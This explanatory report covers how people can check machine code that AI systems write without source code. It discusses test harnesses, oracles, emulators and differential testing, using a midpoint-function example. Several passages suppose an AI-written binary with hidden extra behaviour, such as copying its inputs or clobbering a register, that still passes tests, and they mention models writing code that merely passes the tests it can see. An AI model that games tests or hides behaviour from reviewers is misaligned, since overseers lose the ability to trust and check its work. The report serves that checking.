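# Checking machine code written by AI: tests, proofs, and who writes the tests

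## What changes when AI writes machine code with no source code?

Machine code consists of the numeric instructions that a processor executes directly. Few people write it by hand. Programmers usually write source code in a language meant for people to read, such as C, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code by fixed rules. Almost every program has therefore had source code, and anyone with access to it could start checking the program by reading it. AI systems have begun to write machine code directly, with no source code. To check such a program, people can instead run it, analyze it with other software, or try to prove something about it.

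### From source code to binary

GCC, a free compiler for C and several other languages, works in up to four stages. Preprocessing pastes in shared files and expands the programmer's abbreviations. Compilation proper then produces assembly, a textual notation for machine code with roughly one line per instruction. An assembler turns each assembly file into an object file, and a linker combines the object files into a binary, or executable, which is a file of machine code and data that is ready to run. A programmer can stop GCC partway and inspect its output. Turning a binary back into source code is much harder, because the processor doesn't need the names, comments and types that made the source readable, and most of them never reach the final file.

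A small function that returns the midpoint of two whole numbers, rounded down, is enough to show the loss. A specification is a statement of what a program must do, independent of how it does it. This function's specification is to return ⌊(a + b)/2⌋ for any a and b from 0 to 2³² − 1, where the plus sign means ordinary addition and the brackets mean rounding down. Numbers in that range are unsigned 32-bit integers, which a processor stores in 32 binary digits (bits), with no bit for a minus sign.

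The two attempts below at writing the function are for x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Each pair of hexadecimal digits is one byte.

```
Version A:  89 F8 21 F0 31 F7 D1 EF 01 F8 C3
Version B:  8D 04 37 D1 E8 C3
```

One of the two is wrong, and a reader has nothing to go on except that version B is shorter, which an engineer would normally count in its favour. A disassembler, a program that turns machine code into assembly, helps somewhat:

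```
Version A
89 F8       mov eax, edi         eax = a
21 F0       and eax, esi         eax = a AND b
31 F7       xor edi, esi         edi = a XOR b
D1 EF       shr edi, 1           shift edi right by one bit
01 F8       add eax, edi         add the two parts
C3          ret                  return eax

Version B
8D 04 37    lea eax, [rdi+rsi]   eax = a + b
D1 E8       shr eax, 1           shift eax right by one bit
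C3          ret                  return eax
```

The names edi, esi and eax refer to registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. Linux programs follow a convention that puts a in edi, b in esi, and the answer in eax. The prefix r marks the full 64-bit register, so edi is the lower half of rdi. A person added the remarks on the right, which a disassembler would not produce.

Version B is wrong, although it follows the wording of the specification by adding first and halving afterwards. The sum is stored in only 32 bits, so pairs of small numbers always give the right answer, but a sum of 2³² or more loses its top bit. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) gives the example of 2³¹ and 2³¹, whose average comes out as zero. Whenever the sum overflows, as it does for almost half of all possible pairs, the answer is too low by exactly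 2³¹.

Version A avoids the large sum. In binary, a AND b marks the columns where both numbers have a 1, and a XOR b marks the columns where exactly one does, so a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). Tkachov (2026) relies on this identity in *match.pd*, a proposed change to GCC. Halving both sides gives (a AND b) plus half of (a XOR b), and the right shift does the halving and drops any remainder. The result always lies between the two inputs, so it cannot overflow. For example, take the 4-bit numbers 13 and 6, which are 1101 and 0110 in binary. AND gives 0100, which is 4. XOR gives 1011, which is 11, and the shift makes that 5. The total is 9, the correct average rounded down. Adding first gives 19, which exceeds the 4-bit maximum of 15 and wraps round to 3, so halving it returns 1.

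An expert who reads the disassembly will spot the overflow in version B within seconds, but that is much less reassuring for a program of several million instructions.

### What people do with source code

Before a change goes into a serious project, a second person usually reads it. Tkachov's patch makes GCC replace a longer overflow-free average with version A's formula, and a comment in the patch gave the new operation count as three instead of five. The reviewer, Jeffrey Law, counted four instead of six and asked for the comment to be corrected if needed. Law had also wondered whether the new rule would stop GCC from finding a special averaging instruction on another type of processor, but tested the most important case, which still worked, and approved the patch. Law could catch the miscount because the patch stated its purpose in words next to the code, so the two could be compared.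 A reviewer could not do this with version B, because its six bytes come with no stated purpose.

Even so, people can miss bugs in source code that is open to read. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described one in the Java standard library's binary search, a routine that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle. The calculation of the midpoint could overflow. Bloch had written the routine, and the bug remained there for about nine years. The same bug remained for two decades in a well-known textbook by Jon Bentley, who had proved the program correct and then tested it.

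Programmers also compare versions of a program. Git, the usual tool for keeping a project's history, shows a change to source code as the lines removed and added. For two binaries, it prints by default only that the files "differ". A user can set Git to convert the files to text first, and a disassembler could do this for machine code. This would work well for a function of six instructions, but if an AI has rewritten a whole program to fix one fault, the list of differences may be nearly as long as the program.

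Likewise, one Git command for tracing faults depends on source code and another does not. `git blame` shows who last changed each line of a file, and when, so it needs lines. `git bisect` needs only a way to tell a good version from a bad one. The user names a version that worked and one that fails, Git fetches a version halfway between them for testing, and the search keeps halving the range until it finds the first bad version. A script can test each version. `git bisect` therefore works on binaries, but the search ends at a faulty binary rather than a source code change that somebody could read.

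Losing the source code does more harm to static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST, concede that nobody can examine binaries as thoroughly and efficiently as readable source. Reps, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, explain that analysis tools for source code start with a list of variables, their types, the boundaries between procedures and a map of which procedure calls which. A binary without debugging information has none of these, and a number in it looks the same as a memory address. Even where an instruction begins is uncertain, because x86 instructions vary in length. For example, a tool that starts reading version B one byte late, at 04, still finds valid code, which adds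 55 to the lowest byte of eax, halves eax and returns.

Tools can recover some of this. CodeSurfer/x86, built by Reps and colleagues, recovers a good approximation of a binary's variables by relying on the layout that compilers produce, with ordinary procedures, variables at fixed positions and no instructions that overwrite other instructions. Where a binary departs from that layout, CodeSurfer/x86 issues a warning and continues as if the departure had not happened. MCVETO, a later tool from the same group, does follow such departures, including self-modifying code. This difference could matter a good deal for AI-written binaries, since an AI that writes bytes directly need not follow a compiler's conventions.

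Examining binaries still has some merit, because it checks the code that runs. In *WYSINWYX*, short for "what you see is not what you execute", Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) pointed out that processors never run source code, so an analysis of the source can miss faults that exist only in the machine code.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of rules for contributors, bars AI agents from signing off on a change. A human must review all the AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it, and sign off. People can sign off on a binary too, and a court or an employer could hold them to it, but without source code they would be signing for something they had not read.

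Testing a program by running it works just as well without source code. Black and colleagues recommend eleven techniques as a minimum, and several need little more than a program that runs: test cases drawn from the specification, test cases that caught earlier bugs, and fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to try to make it fail.

### How much reading people have already given up

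Many teams have an AI write source code and a person review it, as they would a colleague's work. Some teams release AI-written source code without reading it but keep it, so that someone can study it after an accident. When an AI writes the binary directly, there is no source code to review or to study later.

Source code that no person has read is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI agents wrote for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and other AI agents were the only reviewers of a further 23%. Roughly one in six had a recorded human review. The share that a person read is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

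By one measure, review is becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked projects that accept agent-written changes, and the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that do skip reviews seem to choose by perceived risk, merging 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of agents' changes to tests without review. This is a concern if tests are going to replace reading the code. Both studies concern source code, which the people who skipped a review could have read.

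StrongDM, a company that makes access-management and security software, has dropped human code review on principle. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes the company's "Software Factory", in which humans design specifications, curate test scenarios and watch the scores, while AI agents write, test and ship the code. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) quotes the team's summary that the agents "converge without human review". Still, the agents produce source code, so an investigator could read it if something went wrong, and the company could resume review at any time. A team whose AI wrote binaries directly, as Elon Musk has predicted AI will do, could not return to review so easily.

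### What "can we trust it?" asks

People who ask whether they can trust a program may want to know whether it does what someone requested, whether it does anything else, or whether the request itself was right. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Tests mostly check whether a program does what somebody asked for. In a test, someone gives the program an input, observes the output and judges whether it is right. Whatever judges the output is called the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The input, program and output are usually easy to get, as *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out, but the oracle is harder because it needs a source for the right answer. Barr and colleagues measure oracles against an imaginary oracle that is never mistaken, which they call the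 "ground truth". An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

Suppose a tester tries both midpoint functions on 2³¹ and 2³¹, and computes the expected answer as (a + b)/2 in 32-bit arithmetic, which gives zero. Version B passes and version A fails, so the oracle is neither sound nor complete. Barr and colleagues note that when no automatic oracle will do, the last resort is a person who judges the output, and that person's time is expensive.

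A program can return correct results and still do something it shouldn't. If a few instructions were added to version A to copy both inputs to another part of memory, every midpoint it returned would still be correct. The specification covers only the returned number, so it doesn't rule out the copying, and a test that checks only that number won't detect it. Under Black and colleagues' definition of assurance, software should both do what its developers intended and be sufficiently free of vulnerabilities, whether planted or accidental. Someone reading source code might notice a line that doesn't belong.

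Black and colleagues use specifications only as a reference for testing and do not consider whether the request itself was right. Yet the request determines which midpoint function is faulty. One of Bloch's repairs for the Java library was to add the two numbers and then shift right by one, which is version B. It is correct there because the inputs are list positions, which Java keeps below 2³¹, so two of them can never add up to 2³². Version A fails when used for temperatures, which can be negative. A processor stores −2 as 4,294,967,294, and given −2 and 0 version A returns 2,147,483,647. Changing one bit, which turns the byte EF into FF, makes the shift preserve the minus sign. The function then handles temperatures correctly but fails on large unsigned numbers. Even an inspector skilled at reading machine code cannot tell from the code which of the two the customer wanted.

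## How well can AI write machine code today?

At a staff meeting of the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that people would stop writing code, "maybe even by the end of this year", and that AI would create "the binary directly". Musk had commercial reasons to sound confident. Babu and Hu, who reported the remark for Reuters, noted that xAI was making coding a priority and that SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

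By early December, AI systems could write small, working programs directly in machine code, without source code. At least one of these programs ran faster than an established program that does the same job. But people still used source code. Even OpenAI, which wants as much speed as possible from its own AI chip, has its models write that chip's software in a programming language.

### Assembly before 2026

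AI found useful machine instructions before chatbots could write any reliably. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz et al., 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trial and error to write short sorting routines in assembly. It added one instruction per move, as if playing a game, and its score rose when the routine sorted test inputs correctly and when the routine ran faster. For three numbers, it found a routine of 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. It saved the instruction in the step that finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C, so the routine only had to compare A and B.

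Programs this short are easy to check. Three numbers can arrive in only 13 orders, counting ties, so a tester can try them all. DeepMind also translated the routines into C++ before contributing them to a widely used standard library, so the library's maintainers had source code to read, unlike the user of an AI-written binary. The routines sped up the library's sorting by up to 70% for lists of five items and by about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

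General-purpose language models did much worse at first. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a test called CompilerEval from 20 short C routines, such as matrix multiplication and image rotation. They asked four models to translate each routine into assembly, then inserted each answer into a template containing the rest of the program. An answer succeeded if it assembled, ran and gave the right result. Two ordinary compilers served as the benchmark. Each model had 200 attempts at each routine. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 27.85% of its attempts for x86 processors. It did somewhat better for two processor families with simpler instructions, RISC-V (32.30%) and ARM (35.02%).

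Most of the errors were elementary, such as using invalid instructions and registers or defining the same name twice. Errors of this kind, which stop a program from being built, made up about 88% of the 18,375 that Zhang and colleagues counted. Another 9% were crashes or illegal instructions when the program ran, and only 3% were wrong results.

That pattern makes checking fairly easy, because nobody can overlook a program that won't build. It would not carry over to raw bytes, which reach the processor without going through an assembler. Suppose an AI gets one digit wrong in version A of the midpoint function and writes 03 F8 instead of 01 F8. The processor still adds the two parts but leaves the sum in edi, while the caller reads the answer from eax, so the function returns a AND b. For 13 and 6 it returns 4 instead of 9, but it is still correct whenever the two inputs are equal.

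Several remedies helped a little. Prompts aimed at the typical errors raised the average success rate by 2.32 percentage points, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, beat GPT-4o by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues were optimistic about models trained specially for the task, but concluded that relying on general-purpose models alone "lacks practical value at the current stage". The study, published in November 2025, tested models from 2024, and its conclusion held for about a year.

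### Programs written as raw bytes

In late November 2026 the programmer Alexey Fateev published a contest between Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. According to TechRadar's *Developer 'deletes Linux' to make AI run up to 54% faster*, each model had to write an inference engine, the program that runs a trained language model, in raw hexadecimal with no compiler or assembler. The engine had to run Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on Linux.

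Gemini's engine produced 188.93 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and Claude's produced 125.13, compared with 103.82 for llama.cpp, a popular open-source engine. Fateev had also written an engine for the same model by hand in assembly. Claude's engine was about as fast as the hand-written one on Linux, and Gemini's was about 41% faster than a version Fateev had built to run without Linux.

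TechRadar doesn't give the size of the two AI-written hexadecimal engines. Fateev's hand-written engine is 14.7 KB, or about 29,400 hexadecimal digits, which is more than a thousand times the length of version A. If the AI-written engines are close to that size, an expert could still work through one, but it would take a long time.

Fateev checked the engines by timing them. Speed is weak evidence that an engine produces the right text, because skipping part of the calculation would also make it faster. Fateev gave the hand-written engine a better test by comparing its output with that of PyTorch, a standard library for running such models, and all 64 tokens matched. TechRadar reports no such comparison for the AI-written engines, although it would be easy to make because plenty of existing software runs Qwen3-0.6B and could supply the correct output.

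A day later Fateev posted an experiment in repairing machine code. A 74 KB program and a small language model, MiniCPM5-2B, run beneath the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When the kernel faults, the program freezes it and the model proposes a patch in machine code. The program then checks the patch, writes it into memory and resumes the kernel. Fateev reports success in 119 of 122 scenarios held back for testing, including some where the right decision was to leave the code alone.

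These patches can be tiny. The one Fateev demonstrated replaces the faulting instruction with NOPs, which do nothing, so the computer keeps running but never performs the write that caused the fault. Replacing the add instruction in version A with NOPs would produce the same wrong midpoints as the slip with 03 F8. Whether such a patch counts as a repair depends on what the missing instruction was for. Fateev's own test module triggered all the faults, so the scenarios are also weak evidence of how the model would handle accidental faults.

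Another way to make the task easier is to design the processor for the AI. In llmtobinary's public demo, *an AI writes the machine code*, anyone can describe a program in words and watch an AI write it, byte by byte, for ANMA-1, a virtual chip that runs in the browser. The site gives no program sizes or success rates, and users check the programs mostly by watching them run. This works quite well for the platform game, one of the demo's programs, because a character that falls through the floor is hard to miss, but it would work badly for a payroll program.

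### Code that its own engineers couldn't explain

OpenAI says that AI has also written low-level code for Jalapeño, its first chip for running language models, and that the company's models helped improve the chip's circuits. The code consists of kernels, routines that each carry out one mathematical operation on a specialised chip.

Jordan Nanos, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, visited OpenAI to evaluate the chip and later discussed the code in a video. According to a Russian news report on the video (Antipov, 2026, *Первый шаг к восстанию машин уже сделан*), the visitors and OpenAI's engineers looked through a file of about 30,000 lines written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The engineers understood the chip and the principles of the software, but as they went line by line, they repeatedly admitted that they couldn't immediately explain what a particular instruction was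 for. Nanos called the code "slop" because of how it looked, but it gave correct results, ran fast and passed its checks.

According to SemiAnalysis's written account, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), single kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and OpenAI checks them with correctness tests and a sanitizer, a tool that detects errors in a running program, such as reading the wrong part of memory. The analysts also confirmed that language models scored as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when run on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. A serious fault in a kernel would probably have lowered those scores, but a fault that appears only on rare inputs might not have.

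It is less clear how much people guided the work. Shan and colleagues write that Codex produced efficient kernels without OpenAI's kernel engineers intervening. In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, stressed the importance of talented engineers guiding the AI. He also said the team was "shocked" by how much Codex had improved between November 2025 and May 2026. Shan's and Ho's accounts could both be right if people set the goals and tests and let Codex write the instructions, which is roughly how Nanos expects such work to go.

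Codex wrote the kernels in Gluon, a low-level programming language from OpenAI, and a compiler turns them into machine code for the chip. An engineer with enough time could presumably work out what every line does. But the engineers struggled even though the code had names and structure, which a binary of the same length would lack.

Jalapeño also seems to be a favourable case, with a rich company behind it and good tests. More generally, *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, an MLSys abstract for a 2026 conference talk, states that very few AI-written kernels for graphics processors (GPUs) are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 such kernels that a public system had accepted as correct and found that 39.5% were broken. Those kernels were source code too, but the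 system had tested them by running them, and tests that loose would let through faulty binaries just as easily.

### What people gain by skipping source code

Fateev's contest doesn't show that Gemini's engine got its speed from being written in bytes. Any instructions written in hexadecimal can also be written in assembly. The engine's advantage over llama.cpp was its narrower job. llama.cpp has to run many models on many kinds of computer, while a program for a single model can leave a great deal out. An AI might have done as well by writing equally specialised C. OpenAI got its speed gains with AI-written source code. *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, for selected parts of one language model, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by OpenAI's human experts.

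Memory bandwidth also limits how fast any engine can run, because the processor must read all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. TechRadar calculates that Fateev's hand-written system used about 42% of the processor's theoretical memory bandwidth at its best. If Gemini's engine ran on the same processor and read the same weights, it used about 60% of that bandwidth, so rewriting its instructions could not double its speed.

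The case for letting AI write the instructions is stronger for a new chip, because the back end of a compiler, the part that produces instructions for a particular processor, is expensive to build and maintain. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) cite this expense in *AI as a Compiler* as their reason for testing whether language models can replace the back end of Triton, a compiler for GPU programs. If an AI can write the bytes itself, as it does for ANMA-1, a chip can have software before anyone has built a compiler for it. OpenAI says it designed Jalapeño to be a predictable target for AI as well as for human programmers.

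Small size matters less often. A 14.7 KB engine is tiny by current standards, but it reads about 614 MiB of weights, so the saving makes no practical difference on a server. It could matter in a device with little memory, such as a hearing aid.

### What holds the practice back

Length becomes a problem as programs grow. The midpoint function's 11 bytes take no more room on the page than the same formula in C. In a larger program, though, a line of source code can call a library that someone else has written, while an AI writing a self-contained binary has to write out all the code. A 100 MB program is 200 million hexadecimal digits long. Barber (2026) points out in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* that tuning a kernel is a search, and each attempt takes money and time because it uses tokens and calls to outside tools. Barber quotes the team behind TVM, a compiler for machine-learning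 programs, who want to keep a small shared compiler so that AI agents don't have to reinvent the same machinery for every kernel.

Changing a finished binary is also awkward. A jump instruction on an x86 processor usually records how many bytes to skip. If an AI inserts a three-byte instruction, every jump that passes over it falls three bytes short and must be updated. The shortest kind of jump reaches at most 127 bytes forward, so some jumps may need a longer form, which shifts the code after them again. An assembler handles this automatically, but an AI that works in hexadecimal has to get every distance right itself or write a tool that does this part of an assembler's job.

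Machine code is also less portable than C. Version A of the midpoint function works on a Linux PC. On Windows, with the same processor, the calling convention puts the inputs in ecx and edx, so the same 11 bytes would return the midpoint of whatever was in edi and esi. A phone with an ARM processor would not decode them as the same instructions. Someone with the C version only has to recompile it for each machine.

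In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey 159 studies of language models and compilers and name correctness and scalability as the critical hurdles. They expect the most from hybrid systems, which combine a language model with conventional tools. In the most cautious designs they describe, the model only chooses among valid changes that the compiler already supports. This prevents the model from breaking the program, but also from finding optimisations that the compiler's builders never thought of. They point out that when the model writes the instructions itself, something else has to validate the result. For a binary with no source code, that means checking it again for every new processor and after every repair.

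## How can a test written in a high-level language check a binary?

A test only checks a program's behaviour, so people can write it in a language such as Python even if nobody can read the program. They can then read the test to see what it checks, argue about it and correct it.

### Running the midpoint function from Python

Programmers call the code that runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results a test harness. This one, for a Linux PC, tests version A of the midpoint function:

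```python
import ctypes, mmap

code = bytes.fromhex("89 F8 21 F0 31 F7 D1 EF 01 F8 C3")
memory = mmap.mmap(-1, len(code),
                   prot=mmap.PROT_READ | mmap.PROT_WRITE | mmap.PROT_EXEC)
memory.write(code)
address = ctypes.addressof(ctypes.c_char.from_buffer(memory))

u32 = ctypes.c_uint32
midpoint = ctypes.CFUNCTYPE(u32, u32, u32)(address)

for a, b in [(13, 6), (7, 7), (2**31, 2**31), (2**32 - 1, 2**32 - 2)]:
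    result, expected = midpoint(a, b), (a + b) // 2
    print(a, b, result, "ok" if result == expected else "WRONG")
```

The harness first converts the hexadecimal digits into eleven bytes. It then calls `mmap` to get a block of memory from Linux with permission to execute its contents, because the processor will not run bytes in memory meant only for data. The harness copies the bytes there and finds their address. `CFUNCTYPE` declares that this address holds a function that takes two unsigned 32-bit integers and returns another. Python's `ctypes` library can then follow the machine's calling convention. It puts a and b in the right registers, jumps to the first byte, and collects the answer when the function returns.

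The test computes the expected answer as `(a + b) // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down. Version B fails with the same formula, but the formula is safe in Python because whole numbers there have no fixed size. Version A passes all four tests. With version B's six bytes in its place, the first two pairs still pass, but the third gives 0 instead of 2,147,483,648 and the fourth gives 2,147,483,646 instead of 4,294,967,294. The choice of pairs matters, because the pair 7 and 7 alone would also have passed the faulty copy of version A that contains 03 F8.

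Most of the harness just connects the test to the binary, but a mistake there can make a correct program fail. If the declaration used signed integers, `ctypes` would read the correct answer 2³¹ as −2,147,483,648 and version A would fail the third test. An expert has to get these lines right once and can then reuse them for any function with the same kinds of input and output. The customer needs to read only the list of pairs and the formula.

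A complete program needs less setup code, because the operating system loads it. The harness starts the executable, sends it input and reads the output, as it would for a program in any other language.

### What a harness can record besides the answer

If the machine code accesses a forbidden address, it crashes the process it runs in, which in the harness above is Python itself. A safer harness runs the code in a separate process, records how that process ended, and stops it after a time limit in case the code loops forever. The separate process also prevents the code from overwriting the harness's memory, including the expected answers.

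Registers need a separate check. The Linux convention lets a function change edi, as version A does, but requires it to leave rbx and a few other registers unchanged when it returns. Suppose an AI added the two bytes 31 DB, which set rbx to zero, at the start of version A. Every midpoint would still be correct, but the calling program would lose any value it kept in rbx and might fail much later, somewhere else. Python can't read the registers directly, so the tester has to add a short assembly routine that fills them with known values before the call and compares them afterwards.

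To check memory, a harness can compare a block before and after the call, or place forbidden areas on either side of the block so that any overrun causes a crash. The Linux tool strace lists requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data over a network. The midpoint function should make none. Running time is harder to measure for a function this short, because the call from Python takes far longer than the function's six instructions. The tester would have to put the function in a machine-code loop and time millions of calls.

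Each of these checks covers only what the tester thought to look at. A test that compares the wrong block of memory would not detect whether version A had copied its inputs.

A test can monitor all of memory at once by running the binary in an emulator, a program that imitates a processor by reading one instruction at a time and updating simulated registers and memory. Unicorn is a free emulator that works from Python. A tester can set the simulated edi to 13 and esi to 6, run version A up to the final instruction, and read 9 from the simulated eax. Unicorn can also call a Python function at every memory access. Version A doesn't need to write to memory, so a test of a few lines that reports any write would expose the copying wherever the copy went.

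Emulators also let a PC run code for a phone's ARM processor, which helps if an AI has to write a separate binary for each type of processor. But emulators are slow, and their timings are a poor guide to speed on a real chip. A program that depends on the operating system needs an imitation of that too, and any error in the imitation can hide a fault or make correct code appear faulty.

In instrumented execution, the program runs on the real processor with extra instructions, often added by a compiler, that record or check what it does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, changed its compiler to add the checks of AddressSanitizer, a detector of memory errors, and ran its tests with them on every change. If an AI writes a binary without a compiler, the checks can't be added this way. Valgrind, an older tool, can add checks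 to a finished binary while it runs. Its memory checker finds many of the same errors, but it generally misses accesses past the end of a local array, because the binary doesn't record where the array ends.

### Where the right answers come from

One short line gives the right answer for every input to the midpoint function, which is unusual. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, meaning a way to tell whether its output is right, or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. One example is a program that people wrote because they didn't know the answer. In their 2015 survey of this oracle problem, Barr and colleagues noted that some faults need no special oracle, since a crash is wrong for almost any program. To detect other faults, somebody has to supply the right answer or a way to recognise it.

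Worked examples are the simplest source of tests. A customer who cannot program can still check that 13 and 6 should give 9. A customer who measures temperatures might add that −2 and 0 should give −1, which would expose a mistake in the request. But each example covers only one input, and a test can also be too strict and reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped recommending this widely used benchmark of AI coding skill in February 2026 partly because its tests could reject correct repairs. Those repairs were source code, but an overly strict test would reject a correct binary too.

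An executable specification is a rule that a computer can evaluate. If m is the function's answer, the rule for the midpoint is `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1`. Only the correct m satisfies it, and the computer can check the rule without calculating the midpoint itself. This saves little work here, but it saves a lot when a problem's answer is hard to find and easy to check.

An incomplete rule can let a wrong program pass. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule "the output is in order" without sorting anything. The compiler researcher John Regehr, in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), recommends combining rules that guard against opposite faults. Regehr had Codex write routines that a compiler uses to work out facts about a value before the program runs, such as which of its bits must be zero. One tool checked that a routine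 never reported anything false, and another measured how much information it reported. A routine that reports nothing passes the first check but does badly on the second. With both tools, Codex produced better routines than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler. These routines were source code, but the two rules concern only the routines' answers.

A reference implementation computes the full answer for any input. It can be very slow because it runs only during testing, so its author can choose the most obvious method at every step and leave out the optimizations that make fast code hard to follow. For Fateev's contest, a plain Python version of the language model might take a few hundred lines and run thousands of times slower than Gemini's engine, but a person could compare it line by line with a published description of the model.

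A high-level reference gives people back something they can check. Two people can review it, Git can show how it changed, and it can stay the same while an AI rewrites the binary for each new processor. Reading the reference can show that the request was right, but it can't rule out extra behaviour in the binary, which is the program that runs. The tests compare the two only on the inputs that someone tried.

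The comparison can also require some judgement. Computers round fractions at every step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A fast inference engine adds numbers in a different order from a simple one, so the harness has to allow small differences, up to a limit that someone has to choose.

Sometimes a test can use an existing program as its reference. In MultiLangBench, a test that OpenAI published in October 2026, a model has to build a working copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, in one of 20 programming languages. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) explains that the harness gives the new program a database and an instruction, then compares the result with the original SQLite's. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average and 72%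 in COBOL, the hardest language, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*. All these programs began as source code, but the comparison doesn't depend on the code, so it works for all 20 languages and would work equally well for a copy of SQLite written in raw bytes.

### Using the old version as the oracle

When a binary replaces an existing program, the old program can serve as the oracle. In differential testing, the tester gives both programs the same inputs and looks for different outputs.

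Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, used this method on code in three forms. Their system, ACCLAIM, speeds up C programs by letting a language model rewrite them as C source code, as assembly, or in the compiler's intermediate representation, a form between the two. Before the rewriting starts, a testing agent, also a language model, reads the original program and writes a script that generates test inputs. ACCLAIM builds each rewrite into an executable, runs it on 10 inputs meant to expose errors and 5 larger ones meant to measure speed, and compares each output with the original program's. The rewriting model doesn't see the full tests, so that it can't easily write code that merely passes them.

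The same procedure checks C, the intermediate form and assembly, because each is an executable by the time it runs. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, 53.5% of the rewrites in C passed every test, compared with 45.4% in the intermediate form and 48.3% in assembly. Most of the speed gain also came from the rewrites in C. These results are the closest evidence here on AI-written binaries. The same checking would work on such binaries, but the pass rates might differ, since the model was improving a compiler's assembly rather than writing its own from scratch.

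A pass in this experiment means agreement on only 15 inputs. The testing agent also failed to write a usable script for 205 of the 3,365 problems in the original collection, so Mikek and colleagues left those out. The contest programs were short, and an agent would presumably fail more often on larger ones.

OpenAI set a stricter standard for translating COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. Its models had to rewrite COBOL programs in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust. Tests that the model could not see compared the new program's output with the original's. Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare* reports that a translation counted as a success only if it passed every test. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 97.9% of the tasks with high reasoning effort and 86.6% with low effort. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 5.4%.

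Under this rule, a program that passes 99 out of 100 tests scores zero, so the 97.9% score is more impressive than a 97.9% average pass rate would be. The rule suits banking, where small differences matter. Exame notes that OpenAI warns of translations that round a value where the original program cut off the extra digits. The new program would run normally but turn 10.567 into 10.57 instead of 10.56.

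The result still depends on how thorough the hidden tests were, and Online Tech Tips (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published them. On a code-migration benchmark from the testing firm Vals AI, which also uses hidden tests, the same model scored 63.5% on command-line programs and the best model scored 69.8%. The tasks differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a bank could not safely assume that its programs resemble OpenAI's. OpenAI says that production use still requires expert review and testing against the system's business rules.

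The tests checked the COBOL programs and their translations much as they would check binaries, though both were source code. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) gives two reasons why such translations are hard to evaluate. Evaluators can't see why the language model produced a particular translation, and no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Both reasons also apply to machine code.

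When an old program serves as the oracle, the test treats its mistakes as correct. Suppose a company has used version B for years and asks an AI for a faster replacement. Tested against version B, version A fails whenever the sum overflows. The company might want the overflow bug fixed, or it might have other code that relies on the wrong answers. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) discusses a similar addition in C and argues that no model can translate it exactly without knowing how its author meant overflow to work. Differential testing can find the disagreement, but a person who knows the program's purpose has to decide which behavior is right.

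### A million lines accepted on old tests

Bun's team kept its old tests instead of comparing two programs side by side. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and memory errors kept recurring. In May 2026, Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. The change added just over a million lines in 11 days.

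Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they did not depend on whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the full set passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests deleted or skipped.

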